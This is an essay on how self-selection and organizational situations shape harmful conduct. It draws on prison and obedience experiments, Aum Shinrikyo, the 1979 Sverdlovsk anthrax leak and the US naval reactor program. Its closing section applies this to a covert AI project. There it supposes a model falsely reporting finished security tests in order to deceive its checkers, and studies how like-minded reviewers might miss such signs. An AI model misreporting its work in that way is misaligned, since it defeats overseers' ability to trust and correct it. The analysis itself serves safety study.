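The most direct evidence for selection comes from a study of who volunteers for a prison experiment. It was a response to the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which Craig Haney, Curtis Banks and Zimbardo paid male students $15 a day to play guards or prisoners. They chose the 24 most stable of 75 applicants and assigned the roles at random. They planned to run the experiment for up to two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards had become sadistic and several prisoners were in severe distress. They concluded that a powerful situation could make normal young men cruel.

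Random assignment in the Stanford prison experiment should have made the guards and prisoners alike at the start, but the 75 applicants may still have differed from the students who saw the notice and ignored it.

Carnahan and McFarland placed two versions of a notice in student newspapers at universities in Kentucky and Tennessee (*Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, manuscript of *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, 2007). One copied the Stanford experiment's notice almost word for word and asked for men to join "a psychological study of prison life", now for $70 a day. The other left out the words "of prison life". The researchers excluded 48 applicants who reported mental health problems, convictions or repeated antisocial behavior in themselves or their families. The rest filled in personality questionnaires before learning that there would be no prison. The table gives their average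 answers on scales from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Prison-life notice (30 men) | Plain notice (61 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 3.20 | 2.52 |
| Authoritarianism | 2.67 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate others) | 2.99 | 2.71 |
| Narcissism | 3.67 | 3.29 |
| Social dominance (support for some groups ranking above others) | 2.57 | 2.04 |
| Empathy | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| Altruism | 2.45 | 2.57 |

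All seven differences were statistically significant and in the direction that Carnahan and McFarland had predicted. By a rough calculation from their test statistics, if we picked one man at random from each group, the prison-life volunteer would have the higher aggression score nearly three times in four and the higher authoritarianism score about six times in ten. These differences are substantial given that only three words were added, but the two groups still overlapped a great deal.

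The added words also discouraged people from applying. The three universities that carried only the plain notice produced 61 usable applications, while three others with a similar total number of students produced 18 for the prison study. To reach 30 volunteers for the prison study, Carnahan and McFarland had to advertise again at two of the plain-notice universities. This second round of recruitment makes the comparison less clean, although the late applicants didn't differ from the other prison-study volunteers on any trait.

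The prison-life volunteers might have tried to sound tough because they thought the researchers wanted tough people. To check this, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to fill in the questionnaire as if they had responded to one of the two notices. These students' answers did not depend on which notice they imagined, which counts against this explanation.

Personality only moderately predicted which notice the men had answered. A statistical model using all seven traits classified 80% of them correctly, compared with 67% for guessing "plain notice" every time. The model also misclassified almost half of the prison-life volunteers, some of whom may simply have wanted the money.

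#### Haney and Zimbardo's reply

In 2009 Haney and Zimbardo accused Carnahan and McFarland of "persistent dispositionalism", meaning blaming individuals' traits for harm the setting had produced. Haney and Zimbardo's original experiment gives this reply some support. They had interviewed and tested the applicants and kept only those who seemed most normal, and the personality tests did not predict how guards behaved. Carnahan and McFarland never put their own volunteers in a mock prison, so nobody knows whether the more aggressive ones would have been worse guards.

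McFarland and Carnahan (2009) replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* that they appreciated the Stanford prison experiment but thought it an incomplete model of how situations work because it neglected how people get into them. In an earlier manuscript, they note that the Stanford participants averaged 4.57 on an authoritarianism scale, compared with 3.78 among 2,099 people who took the test when it was first developed. But the prisoners scored higher than the guards (4.78 against 4.36), so authoritarianism does not explain the guards' cruelty in particular very well.

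The Stanford experiment has since lost much of its standing for other reasons. The Stanford Daily's *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment* describes the journalist Ben Blum's case that some participants were acting and that the researchers tried to elicit particular behavior. If so, pressure from the researchers may explain more of the abuse than either personality or the role of guard. In the BBC Prison Study, which FORRT's *Stanford Prison Experiment* summarizes, guards who received no instructions on how to behave were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overthrew them. None of this affects the comparison of the two notices, which concerns who volunteered and not what happened at Stanford.

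No direct replication of the comparison is known, but two newer studies also found that the wording of a notice affects who responds. Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024), in *Recruitment strategies bias sampling and shape replicability*, ran three experiments with about 1,000 North American students. Notices that mentioned cash, quick course credit, fun or an interesting topic attracted people with different motives, which sometimes changed the results of the study they joined.

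Kaźmierczak, Zajenkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Self-selection biases in psychological studies*, advertised paid interviews in Poland. People who answered a notice about low mood after a recent crisis reported an average of 40 symptoms of personality disorders, compared with 26 for those who answered a notice about ordinary life events and 20 for people who had never volunteered for a paid study. A recent crisis can cause some of these symptoms, so the people who answered the first notice may have differed from the others in what had just happened to them as much as in their lasting character.

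Self-selection can also happen inside an organization. Carnahan and McFarland cite testimony about Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees in 2003. The guards' company commander said that Charles Graner and Ivan Frederick, two of the leading abusers, had asked to work in the cell block because they had been prison guards at home. The commander, who had no experience of prisons, agreed. He said he learned only afterward that a previous employer had dismissed Graner for similar, though perhaps less severe, conduct.

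### The case for the situation

Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s are much stronger evidence for the influence of the situation than the Stanford experiment, because he changed one thing at a time. An experimenter told each participant to give another man electric shocks, rising from 15 to 450 volts, for wrong answers in a memory test. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* recounts that in the baseline study every participant went to at least 300 volts and 65% went to 450. Bandura plots results from several versions, and the table gives Milgram's figures for eight of them.

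| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person gives the shocks while the participant helps | 92.5% |
| Victim in another room, heard only pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Victim's protests audible | 62.5% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Participant has to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 20% |
| Two other "participants" refuse to continue | 10% |
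| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 0% |

Milgram recruited people for the different versions of his obedience experiment in much the same way and balanced the groups by age and occupation, so differences in character can hardly explain why obedience ranged from 0% to 92.5%. Obedience was highest when participants only helped, which is the position of most employees in a large project. More people resisted when they could see the victim or watch someone else refuse.

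Individual character still mattered to some degree. Milgram and a colleague later found that 40 men who had given every shock were more authoritarian than 40 who had refused. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants were free to decide how many shocks to order, and those with higher scores for psychopathic traits ordered more. An exploratory analysis found a correlation of 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation between people in the number of shocks ordered.

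Milgram's findings have also held up fairly well. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped each session at 150 volts for ethical reasons and found that 70% of participants were prepared to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version. Grzyb and colleagues reported in 2025 that obedience closely matched Milgram's levels. However, some participants may not have believed the shocks were real. Perry and colleagues reanalyzed Milgram's records in 2020 and found that participants who were convinced the victim was in pain were more likely to refuse.

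Bandura and two colleagues tested moral disengagement directly in 1975. Participants could punish a group of problem-solvers with electric shocks, not knowing that nobody received them. They chose stronger shocks when they shared the decision with others or had heard the group described in dehumanizing terms, and the strongest when both were true. Participants who were personally responsible and had heard the group described humanely consistently disapproved of harsh punishment and rarely made excuses for it.

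#### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows about 500 German reserve policemen, mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, many working-class. The regime sent them to Poland largely because they were too old for the army, and they had not signed up to kill anyone. On July 13, 1942, their commander told them they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward.

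Others dropped out during the day, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of the men assigned to shoot continued until they had killed about 1,500 people. Many were shaken and drank heavily that night. The men found later massacres easier, partly because auxiliaries from other countries did much of the shooting and partly because they had got used to killing. Browning emphasizes conformity. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked looking weak or seeming to think himself better than them.

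This is the strongest historical evidence against explaining atrocities by recruitment. If a unit that nobody chose for its cruelty could kill on this scale, an organization doesn't need unusual staff to do terrible things. Daniel Goldhagen objected in 1996 that many perpetrators killed willingly because German society had taught them to hate Jews. That would make the men less representative of people in general, but not show that the battalion had selected them for their hatred.

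Some sorting did happen inside the battalion. Browning describes a core of men who volunteered for firing squads and for hunts for Jews in hiding, a larger group who did what they were told, and a minority who found ways to avoid shooting. His evidence comes mainly from interrogations by West German prosecutors in the 1960s, when the men had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Even so, the battalion carried out its orders without removing the men who avoided shooting.

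#### How corruption becomes normal

Ordinary workplaces can change people more gradually. Ashforth and Anand, in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), describe three processes that support one another. The organization builds a corrupt practice into its routines, the staff develop excuses for it, and newcomers learn to regard it as acceptable.

A new safety inspector, for example, might first accept lunch from a company he inspects because his colleagues do, then overlook a missing signature, and later sign for a test that nobody carried out. He judges each step against the previous one rather than the standards he started with. By the time he notices how far he has gone, he cannot report the practice without admitting his own part in it.

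Ashforth and Anand rely mostly on theory and cases of known corruption, which don't include organizations where newcomers objected and the practice stopped. Experiments by Welsh and colleagues (2015) provide some support for the claim that newcomers are drawn in gradually. Participants were more likely to cheat when the reward for cheating grew in small steps than when it jumped suddenly, and moral disengagement helped to explain the difference. But the experiments involved small sums over a short period rather than decisions about a career.

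### The banker experiments

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested whether a profession's culture can make its members dishonest. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly assigned them to answer questions about either their work at the bank or everyday life. They then asked each employee to toss a coin ten times and report the results, which nobody checked, with up to $20 at stake on each toss.

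The bankers who had thought about everyday life reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is close to chance. Those who had thought about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. If half of this second group's tosses actually lost and nobody reported a win as a loss, the group reported about 16% of its losing tosses as wins. Thinking about work had no such effect on employees in other industries.

Because the questions were assigned at random, selection into banking can't explain the difference between the two groups. The result suggested that the same people were honest in one frame of mind and less honest in another. But the estimate was imprecise. Treating each toss as independent gives the 6.6-point difference a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 12 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because a few people who lie often can raise a group's average.

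Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with more bank employees, in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and reported in 2019 that reminding them of their work did not make them significantly more dishonest. The effect may exist only in some banks or countries, or the first result may have been partly due to chance. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal suggested another explanation, that banks are more likely to agree to such a study if they are confident in their culture. If they are right, the repeat study could have missed an effect that working in a bank has at those less likely to take part.

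Even the original result concerns only a reminder that lasted a few minutes, so it doesn't establish that years in a bank change anyone's character. It is also compatible with Gill and colleagues' finding that less trustworthy students go into finance, because the two studies measured different things.

### Telling selection from socialization

Researchers can separate moral disengagement that recruits bring with them from what they learn inside by measuring people before they join and then following both those who stay and those who leave, or by using cases where chance decides who joins. In an invented example of the first approach, 100 people join an organization from a large pool, and researchers measure moral disengagement on a scale from 1 to 5.

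| Group and time | Average score |
|---|---|
| The pool, before anyone joins | 2.0 |
| The 100 recruits, before their first day | 2.3 |
| The 60 who will still be there after three years, before their first day | 2.5 |
| The same 60, three years later | 3.0 |

The staff now score 1.0 point above the pool. Entry accounts for 0.3 of that, departures for 0.2 and change on the job for 0.5. A survey of current staff would give only their present score of 3.0. A researcher who had tested the recruits but lost track of who left would compare the recruits' 2.3 with the current staff's 3.0 and attribute the 0.7 difference to the job. To be sure that the 0.5 came from the job, researchers would also need to follow similar people who worked elsewhere, since opinions change with age and events.

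Few studies of harmful work come close to this design. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* tested 40 Belgian officer cadets at the very beginning of their training, alongside 40 university students. The researchers chose this timing so that the cadets would not yet know each other well, but it also means that training could hardly have caused any difference between the groups. To measure what training did, they would have to test the same cadets again years later.

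Argentina used a lottery to decide which young men had to do military service, and Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky (2011) found that those who served were more likely to have a criminal record later. Because the lottery chose the men at random, differences in who joined can't explain this result. But military service also damaged the men's job prospects, and some may have turned to crime for that reason rather than because the army had weakened their consciences.

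Random assignment also shows only how an organization affects people who did not choose to join it. People who chose to join may respond differently to the same pressure, and secret organizations mostly employ such people.

### When each process strengthens the other

Selection can change the situation for the people who stay. In Milgram's experiment, obedience fell to 10% when two other people refused. An organization that repels or loses the people most likely to refuse therefore also loses their influence on everyone else.

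If 10% of an organization's staff would refuse a dangerous order without encouragement, a team of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^10). If recruitment and departures reduce the share to 3%, the chance falls to 26%. The staff's average willingness to refuse has hardly changed, but most teams now have nobody whose refusal the others could follow.

Carnahan and McFarland expected something similar among their volunteers. They cite research on group polarization, in which discussion or comparison with like-minded people strengthens the leanings members already share. In a passage quoted by the British Psychological Society, they suggest that the guards at Stanford and Abu Ghraib may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse". Two or three aggressive guards who might have met disapproval in a mixed group would be encouraged by others like themselves.

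Moral disengagement learned inside an organization also affects who joins and who stays. Staff who have learned to excuse a practice will tend to hire people who don't object to it, and newcomers who do object have more reason to leave. An observer who arrived at this stage would see new recruits quickly adopt their colleagues' excuses and might blame the culture alone, although the people who could have challenged it had already left or had never applied.

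## Staff composition and accidents in secret programs

A workforce with unusual traits is a safety problem only if people with those traits work less safely. Occupational psychologists have tested this for some traits in factories, mines and hospitals and on oil platforms by comparing workers' questionnaire answers with their conduct and injuries. No comparable data are known from inside a secret program. The evidence from these programs consists of case histories, in which staffing is one of several possible causes of an accident.

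### Personality and safety in ordinary workplaces

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled the results of 90 studies. It separated accidents from safety behavior, which includes following rules and voluntary acts such as speaking up and whistleblowing. Safety behavior therefore covers much of an organization's safety practice, which is what staff do to find, report and correct hazards, including stopping work.

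The researchers also studied safety climate, which is how workers perceive their employer's safety policies and practices. A welder who expects to be thanked for stopping a dangerous job perceives a better climate than one who expects to be reprimanded. The table lists the average correlations, corrected for measurement error. Christian and colleagues call correlations below 0.3 weak and those of 0.5 or more strong.

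| Measure | Correlation with safety behavior | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| Belief that one controls events | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| Inclination to take risks | −0.28 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Neuroticism | Too few studies | 0.19 |
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Safety climate, as each worker sees it | 0.49 | −0.14 |
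| Safety climate, as a group sees it | 0.51 | −0.39 |

Climate predicted safety behavior much better than personality did, but the comparison is less clear for accidents. The largest correlation in the column, −0.39 for climate, compares groups of workers, while the correlations for traits compare individuals. Whether a particular worker gets hurt in a given year is largely luck, and some of that luck cancels out in a group's average, which tends to make correlations between groups larger. Among individuals, climate predicted accidents less well than conscientiousness did.

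Risk appetite is the trait in the table most often mentioned in connection with secret work, but the evidence on it is limited. The accident figure comes from three studies of 820 workers in total, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.41, so the true relationship could be moderately strong or absent.

*A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved less unsafely, while extraverted and neurotic people behaved more unsafely. Of these traits, agreeableness explained the most variation in safety behavior. Altruism, anger, impulsiveness and sensation seeking were also related to safety. The findings on agreeableness and altruism are the closest this research comes to moral aversion, since a person who cares about others has more reason to mind harming them, but nobody in these studies had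 to decide whether the work itself was wrong. Safety climate accounted for most of the explained variation, and personality added a smaller but substantial amount.

#### How much an unusual staff would matter

The correlations allow a rough estimate of how much selection could affect safety behavior. If a trait correlates at r with safety behavior, and a staff differs from the pool by d standard deviations on that trait, the staff's average safety behavior should differ by r × d standard deviations. The values of d below are invented, and the calculation assumes that the trait or the climate causes the behavior.

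| Difference from the pool (invented) | Change in safety behavior | Where the average employee would rank in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Staff half a standard deviation more inclined to take risks | −0.14 | 44th percentile |
| Only the boldest 16% join | −0.43 | 33rd percentile |
| Climate half a standard deviation worse | −0.25 | 40th percentile |
| Climate as poor as the worst-rated 16% | −0.75 | 23rd percentile |

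Even if only the boldest sixth of a profession joined a project, its average employee would still behave more safely than a third of that profession. In practice, selection on personality is usually much weaker. A safety climate in the worst sixth of workplaces would reduce safe behavior nearly twice as much as drawing staff only from the boldest sixth.

The estimates for climate may be too high. In 30 of the 31 samples behind the 0.49 figure, workers rated both the climate and their own behavior, so workers who rate everything generously would raise the correlation. Most of the studies also measured everything at one time, so part of the relationship may come from accidents lowering workers' opinion of their employer. But self-reporting can't explain the whole relationship, because climate predicted injuries slightly better when the injury data came from medical or official records than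 when it came from workers.

Safety climate and staffing are also hard to separate, because the staff help to create the climate. He et al. (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, include personality among its possible sources. An analysis that treats everything climate predicts as an effect of climate may therefore understate the effect of who joined.

#### Accidents that nobody reports

Official records miss many accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2016) cites a US government audit which suggested that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of bonuses. An organization that punishes people for reporting accidents can therefore have a better record than a safer one that encourages reporting.

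Moral disengagement may contribute to this silence. Among 1,033 employees of 28 Italian organizations, those who more readily excused breaches of safety rules were also more likely to leave accidents unreported. The association was modest (a standardized coefficient of about 0.24) and was similar among employees who had had an accident. Disengagement was more common in organizations with a technocratic culture and less common in bureaucratic ones, which fits the idea that people learn some of it at work.

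Job insecurity may be another situational cause of unsafe work. In *Safety-related moral disengagement in response to job insecurity*, Probst, Petitta and Barbaranelli found that people who feared for their jobs made more excuses about safety, and that these excuses were associated with less safe work. Surprisingly, the effect was stronger among those who felt well supported by their employer. Officers and specialists with stalled careers may respond in the same way.

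This research mostly concerns harm to workers. A plant could have an excellent safety climate by these measures, with good masks and no injuries, and still dump its solvent into a river. Secret programs can endanger outsiders who don't know the program exists, and case histories are the only evidence available on that kind of harm.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a final war. Its members released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than 20 people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) is a study of the sect's weapons programs, done with help from people who had worked in them. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the researchers interviewed key members at length, including some on death row. The researchers were especially grateful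 to Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who had taken part in the sect's crimes.

People joined the sect for yoga, healing or enlightenment, and even its scientists were not recruited to make weapons. The most devoted members became renunciants, who gave up their property and cut ties with their families. Asahara staffed the secret programs with these renunciants, who had already passed a severe screening for devotion but not for skill in laboratory work.

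Seiichi Endo had been a graduate researcher at Kyoto University. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) describes him as the group's lead biological expert. His program failed, but Asahara kept him in a senior position, and when the sect set up its own "ministries" in 1994, Endo became minister of health. Loyalty may have protected an incompetent man. Asahara could also tell the secret to only a few people, and he may have had no better biologist whom he trusted.

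The chief chemist in the sect's chemical program, Masami Tsuchiya, was a renunciant too, but he had a relevant master's degree and his work succeeded. Selecting for loyalty limited the leaders to whatever skills their devoted members happened to have, which included enough competence for the chemical program but not for the other one.

Both programs had accidents. Members poisoned themselves, and in July 1994 villagers near the sect's main compound complained of foul fumes. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures in the biological program did not deter the group. A company that injured its own chemists and alarmed its neighbors would probably have had to stop, if only because someone would have reported it to inspectors.

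Before its weapons work began, the sect had killed a member to hide an accident. In 1988, while the sect was preparing to seek legal recognition as a religion, a member died during harsh ascetic training. Its leaders burned the body and told no one. Shuji Taguchi, a member who knew about the death, later wanted to leave, and Asahara's followers killed him in February 1989. Anyone who knew what had happened to Taguchi then had good reason to stay and keep quiet. The people who staffed the weapons work had either stayed in the sect after this killing or joined it later.

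Loyalty is only one explanation for the accidents. The sect worked with improvised equipment that no safety inspector ever saw, and the police were slow to investigate the sect, which was a registered religion. Its leaders ordered the subway attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid. Careful chemists would also have had accidents under those conditions, though they might have refused to work under them.

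The former members' testimony also has a weakness, because men convicted of murder have reason to shift responsibility to their guru by saying that they obeyed him and that dissent was impossible. Much of what they say about the sect's obedience is probably true, since the murders and failed experiments are on record, but their claims about their own reluctance are harder to check. We can also learn very little from the sect about how staff behave when they want to avoid harming outsiders, because its members were trying to kill strangers.

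### The Soviet biological program

In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and published their findings in *Science* in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

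Meselson's team interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead, and mapped where each victim had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from a military microbiology facility to the edge of the city. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line. The team found in weather records that the wind had blown from the facility along that line on Monday, April 2. If bad meat had caused the outbreak, it would have been a remarkable coincidence for the cases to follow the wind's path.

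The map shows where the anthrax came from and when it escaped, but nothing about the people who let it out. The main source on them is *Biohazard* (1999), a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. In Alibek's account, a worker removed a clogged air filter and left a note for his supervisor. The supervisor did not copy it into the official logbook before going home. The next supervisor checked the log, saw nothing unusual and started the machinery. Several hours passed before anyone noticed that the filter was missing.

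Alibek was not there and heard the story from colleagues, and the facility belonged to the Defense Ministry rather than to Biopreparat. If the story is right, the immediate failure was an ordinary lapse that a conscientious person could also make, just as a tired nurse might forget to record a dose at the end of a shift. Alibek also describes a plant that ran three shifts around the clock, so time pressure may have contributed. The reliance on a handwritten log, with no second check before the machinery started, may have contributed too.

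Secrecy had more to do with what happened next. By Alibek's account, the officers told their superiors in Moscow but not the city's authorities. Whatever people inside the weapons program thought, none of them warned the city in time. Local doctors began treatment without knowing what their patients had been exposed to, and the security service later took away hospital records. Two pathologists from outside the program, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept notes and tissue samples that contradicted the official story and later helped Western researchers.

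#### Reporting inside the program

Staffing plausibly explains that silence. The security service vetted recruits for political reliability, and many were military doctors who had spent their careers following orders. Alibek recalls that when he joined in the 1970s, an officer told him that a treaty banned biological weapons but that the Americans were surely breaking it. Alibek believed him and thought he was defending his country. His career had not stalled, and he had no taste for cruelty.

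Fear of punishment is an equally plausible explanation for the silence. Anyone who warned the city would have revealed a state secret, which in the Soviet Union could mean prison or worse, so even unusually scrupulous officers might have kept quiet. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know what similar people did when they could speak safely, and no such comparison exists.

Small accidents went unreported too. Alibek writes that he once caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, after a spill at work and secretly treated himself with antibiotics. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, describes in his memoir *Biowarrior* his clashes with the general who ran his institute and the damage that secrecy did to its research. Both men had left or fallen out with the program and had reputations to repair, but Alibek's admission is easier to believe because it does him no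 credit. He was a trained doctor who knew the danger, so ignorance can't explain why he hid the infection.

At least one insider eventually acted on his objections. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 after about 15 years in the program and described it to British intelligence. Like Joseph Rotblat's, his departure is poor evidence of how those who stayed felt.

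### The US naval nuclear program

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program from the late 1940s until 1982. Its reactor designs are still classified. The Navy reports that its ships have accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed the public, a longer record than any commercial operator has.

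Rickover took officers with strong academic records and personally interviewed every candidate, thousands of them over the years. Jimmy Carter recalled that when Rickover asked about his standing at the Naval Academy, he said proudly that he had come 59th in a class of 820. Rickover then asked whether he had always done his best, and Carter admitted that he hadn't. Rickover asked "Why not?" and ended the interview, but Carter still got the job.

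Officers who passed then spent about a year studying reactors in the classroom and operating one on land. Examiners tested whole crews again at sea, and could take a ship's reactor out of service if the crew did badly. The naval program therefore recruited from the top of the class, while Argentina's Battalion 601, also secret, drew disproportionately from the bottom. A secret organization can be selective, but it needs good pay or prestige, work that capable people are proud of, and leaders who will turn applicants away.

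Nobody can say how much the interviews contributed. The candidates Rickover rejected never ran a naval reactor, so there is no way to compare them with those he accepted. His selection also came with much else:

- He insisted on conservative designs and made suppliers rebuild parts that fell short.
- His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him, outside the local chain of command.
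- Commanding officers had to write to him about mistakes and equipment problems.
- The Atomic Energy Commission's expert committee reviewed his reactors' safety, although Rickover held a post in the commission himself and was never fully independent of it.

An average crew under these rules might have done nearly as well. Selection and strict supervision may also have depended on each other, since someone who hated being checked would not have lasted.

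The hazard differed from the one at Sverdlovsk because a submarine crew lives a few meters from the reactor. An officer who ignored a fault would have endangered himself, his friends and the mission, so he didn't need unusual concern for strangers to report it. Few Americans considered the work wrong, so the program was not morally contested in the way that Aum's or the Soviet program was. It therefore shows that a secret program can have a careful staff, but not that a morally contested one can.

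#### Losses and lapses

The record is also worse than the Navy's summary suggests. The submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a burst seawater pipe, which led to an electrical failure and a reactor shutdown, leaving the submarine without the power to surface. The sinking doesn't count as a reactor accident under the Navy's definition.

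The Navy responded with a program called SUBSAFE, which requires records proving that every part keeping the sea out of a submarine meets its specification. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 and has lost only one since, *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Submarines also improved in many other ways, so SUBSAFE can't explain the whole drop in losses. But the main change after *Thresher* was in engineering and paperwork, and the Navy did not have to recruit a different kind of sailor.

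Careful selection did not guarantee honesty. In 2014 the Navy announced that it was expelling at least 34 sailors for sharing answers to qualification exams at a nuclear training site in South Carolina. The exams were meant to maintain standards, but they also gave people a reason to cheat, as targets often do. The cheating had gone on for about seven years. It counts in the program's favor that a sailor eventually reported it and that the Navy published the result.

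By contrast, Soviet nuclear submarines were at least as secret and had several fatal reactor accidents. In 1961, a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 exposed the crew to radiation that killed eight of them within weeks. The crew worked bravely to save the ship, but their commitment could not make up for the shipyard's rushed, poor work.

### Why these cases cannot measure the effect of staffing

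The table puts the three programs side by side.

| Possible cause | Aum Shinrikyo | Sverdlovsk facility | US naval reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Chosen for devotion | Vetted for political reliability | Chosen for ability and repeatedly tested |
| Deadlines | Severe before the subway attack | Production around the clock | Tight for the first submarine |
| Outside oversight | None | None independent of the state's own secrecy | Expert committee and Congress |
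| Concealment | Hid accidents, once by murder | Hid the cause for 13 years | Hid designs, but disclosed major losses |
| Equipment | Improvised | Industrial, with a handwritten log | Conservative designs and strict suppliers |

The Navy did better than the other two on staffing, but it also did better on oversight, concealment and equipment, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Deadlines are a partial exception, because Rickover's team had the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, at sea by January 1955, less than four years after Congress authorized it. A fast schedule alone therefore does not make a program dangerous.

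More cases would help only if they showed the five causes in different combinations. Each cause can be good or bad, so there are 32 possible combinations, and the table has examples of two or three. The most informative case would be a program with devoted, obedient staff but good equipment and an independent inspector, or one with carefully chosen staff and no oversight.

Another problem is the choice of cases, since Aum and Sverdlovsk are famous because of the people they killed, and the naval program is famous partly because of its record. Suppose that eight of ten secret programs known to have had serious accidents had hired for loyalty. That would suggest a link between hiring for loyalty and accidents if only a fifth of all secret programs hired that way, but not if four-fifths did. Nobody knows the true share, because nobody can count the programs that stayed secret and either had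 no accidents or hid them.

No one measured the staff's traits either. Asahara valued devotion and Rickover valued diligence, but the people who worked for them may not have had those traits. A proper test would need many similar facilities, trait measurements taken before people were hired, and accident records that managers couldn't suppress. Government laboratories that handle dangerous materials under a common set of rules might come close to meeting these conditions, if they released the data.

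## How staffing could weaken safety in a covert AI project

The crew of a nuclear submarine can measure radiation, but no instrument can show whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended. The first signs of misalignment, in which a system pursues other goals, may be small and ambiguous.

Suppose a model in a covert AI project reports that it has finished a set of security tests, but the computer's logs show only half of them. The cause could be a harmless bug, or the model could be deceiving the people who check its work. The project will slow down only if someone notices the discrepancy, takes it seriously and reports it, and the leaders accept a delay. Staffing could affect each of these steps. This argument is an inference from other settings, and the figures below for such a project are invented.

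### From warning sign to delay

Noticing that a model's report doesn't match the logs depends more on skill and access than on conscience. An engineer has to know that models sometimes misreport their work and be able to read the logs. A project that can't attract the best specialists, or that prefers obedient ones, may have fewer people who would think to check. Even a capable engineer can miss the mismatch if compartmentation gives one team the model's reports and another the logs.

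Whether the engineer takes the discrepancy seriously depends partly on what he already believes. In the earlier example of selection on optimism, qualified people put the chance of disaster at 30% on average, and those who joined put it at 15%. Let these now be their estimates of the chance that the model is misaligned, and suppose that a misaligned model is four times as likely as a sound one to produce a false report. Each person should then multiply his odds by four:

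average person in the pool: (30/70) × 4 = 1.71, or a 63% chance of misalignment

average employee: (15/85) × 4 = 0.71, or a 41% chance

Both people have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the first now thinks the model is probably misaligned and the second still thinks it is probably sound. If staff raise an alarm only when they think misalignment is more likely than not, the average employee stays quiet. A deeply committed employee may also give the evidence too little weight because he doesn't want the model to be misaligned.

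Different factors affect whether an engineer reports a problem. One with few other job prospects has more to lose by annoying his superiors, and one who is used to making excuses for his own conduct may decide that the logs are someone else's responsibility. If the people most willing to object have already left, those who remain also have no example to follow.

Leaders make the final decision on whether to delay. Recruitment filters them least because they often started the project and chose to hide it. They may believe that a rival is close behind, and an engineer's doubtful log entry is weak evidence for a delay of months. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects an organization's incentives to favor people who make less cautious safety assessments unless it has strong safeguards. If she is right, promotion would continue the sorting that recruitment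 began, and the people who decide on delays would be less cautious than their subordinates.

### When reviewers think alike

The first three steps together determine how likely a reviewer is to object. If a reviewer notices half of all problems, takes half of those seriously and reports 80% of the ones he takes seriously, he objects to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of problems. If selection and secrecy reduce the three figures to 40%, 25% and 50%, he objects to 5%.

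If n reviewers act independently and each objects with probability p, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives this chance for three teams. Its last column drops the assumption of independence.

| Review team (invented figures) | Chance that each reviewer objects | At least one objects, if independent | At least one objects, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
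| Ten reviewers | 20% | 89% | 50% |
| Ten reviewers | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| Five reviewers | 5% | 23% | 20% |

People who passed the same filters probably don't judge problems independently of one another. They may have studied with the same professors, read the same internal documents and joined because they were similarly optimistic. If so, when one of them overlooks a problem, the others are likely to overlook it too.

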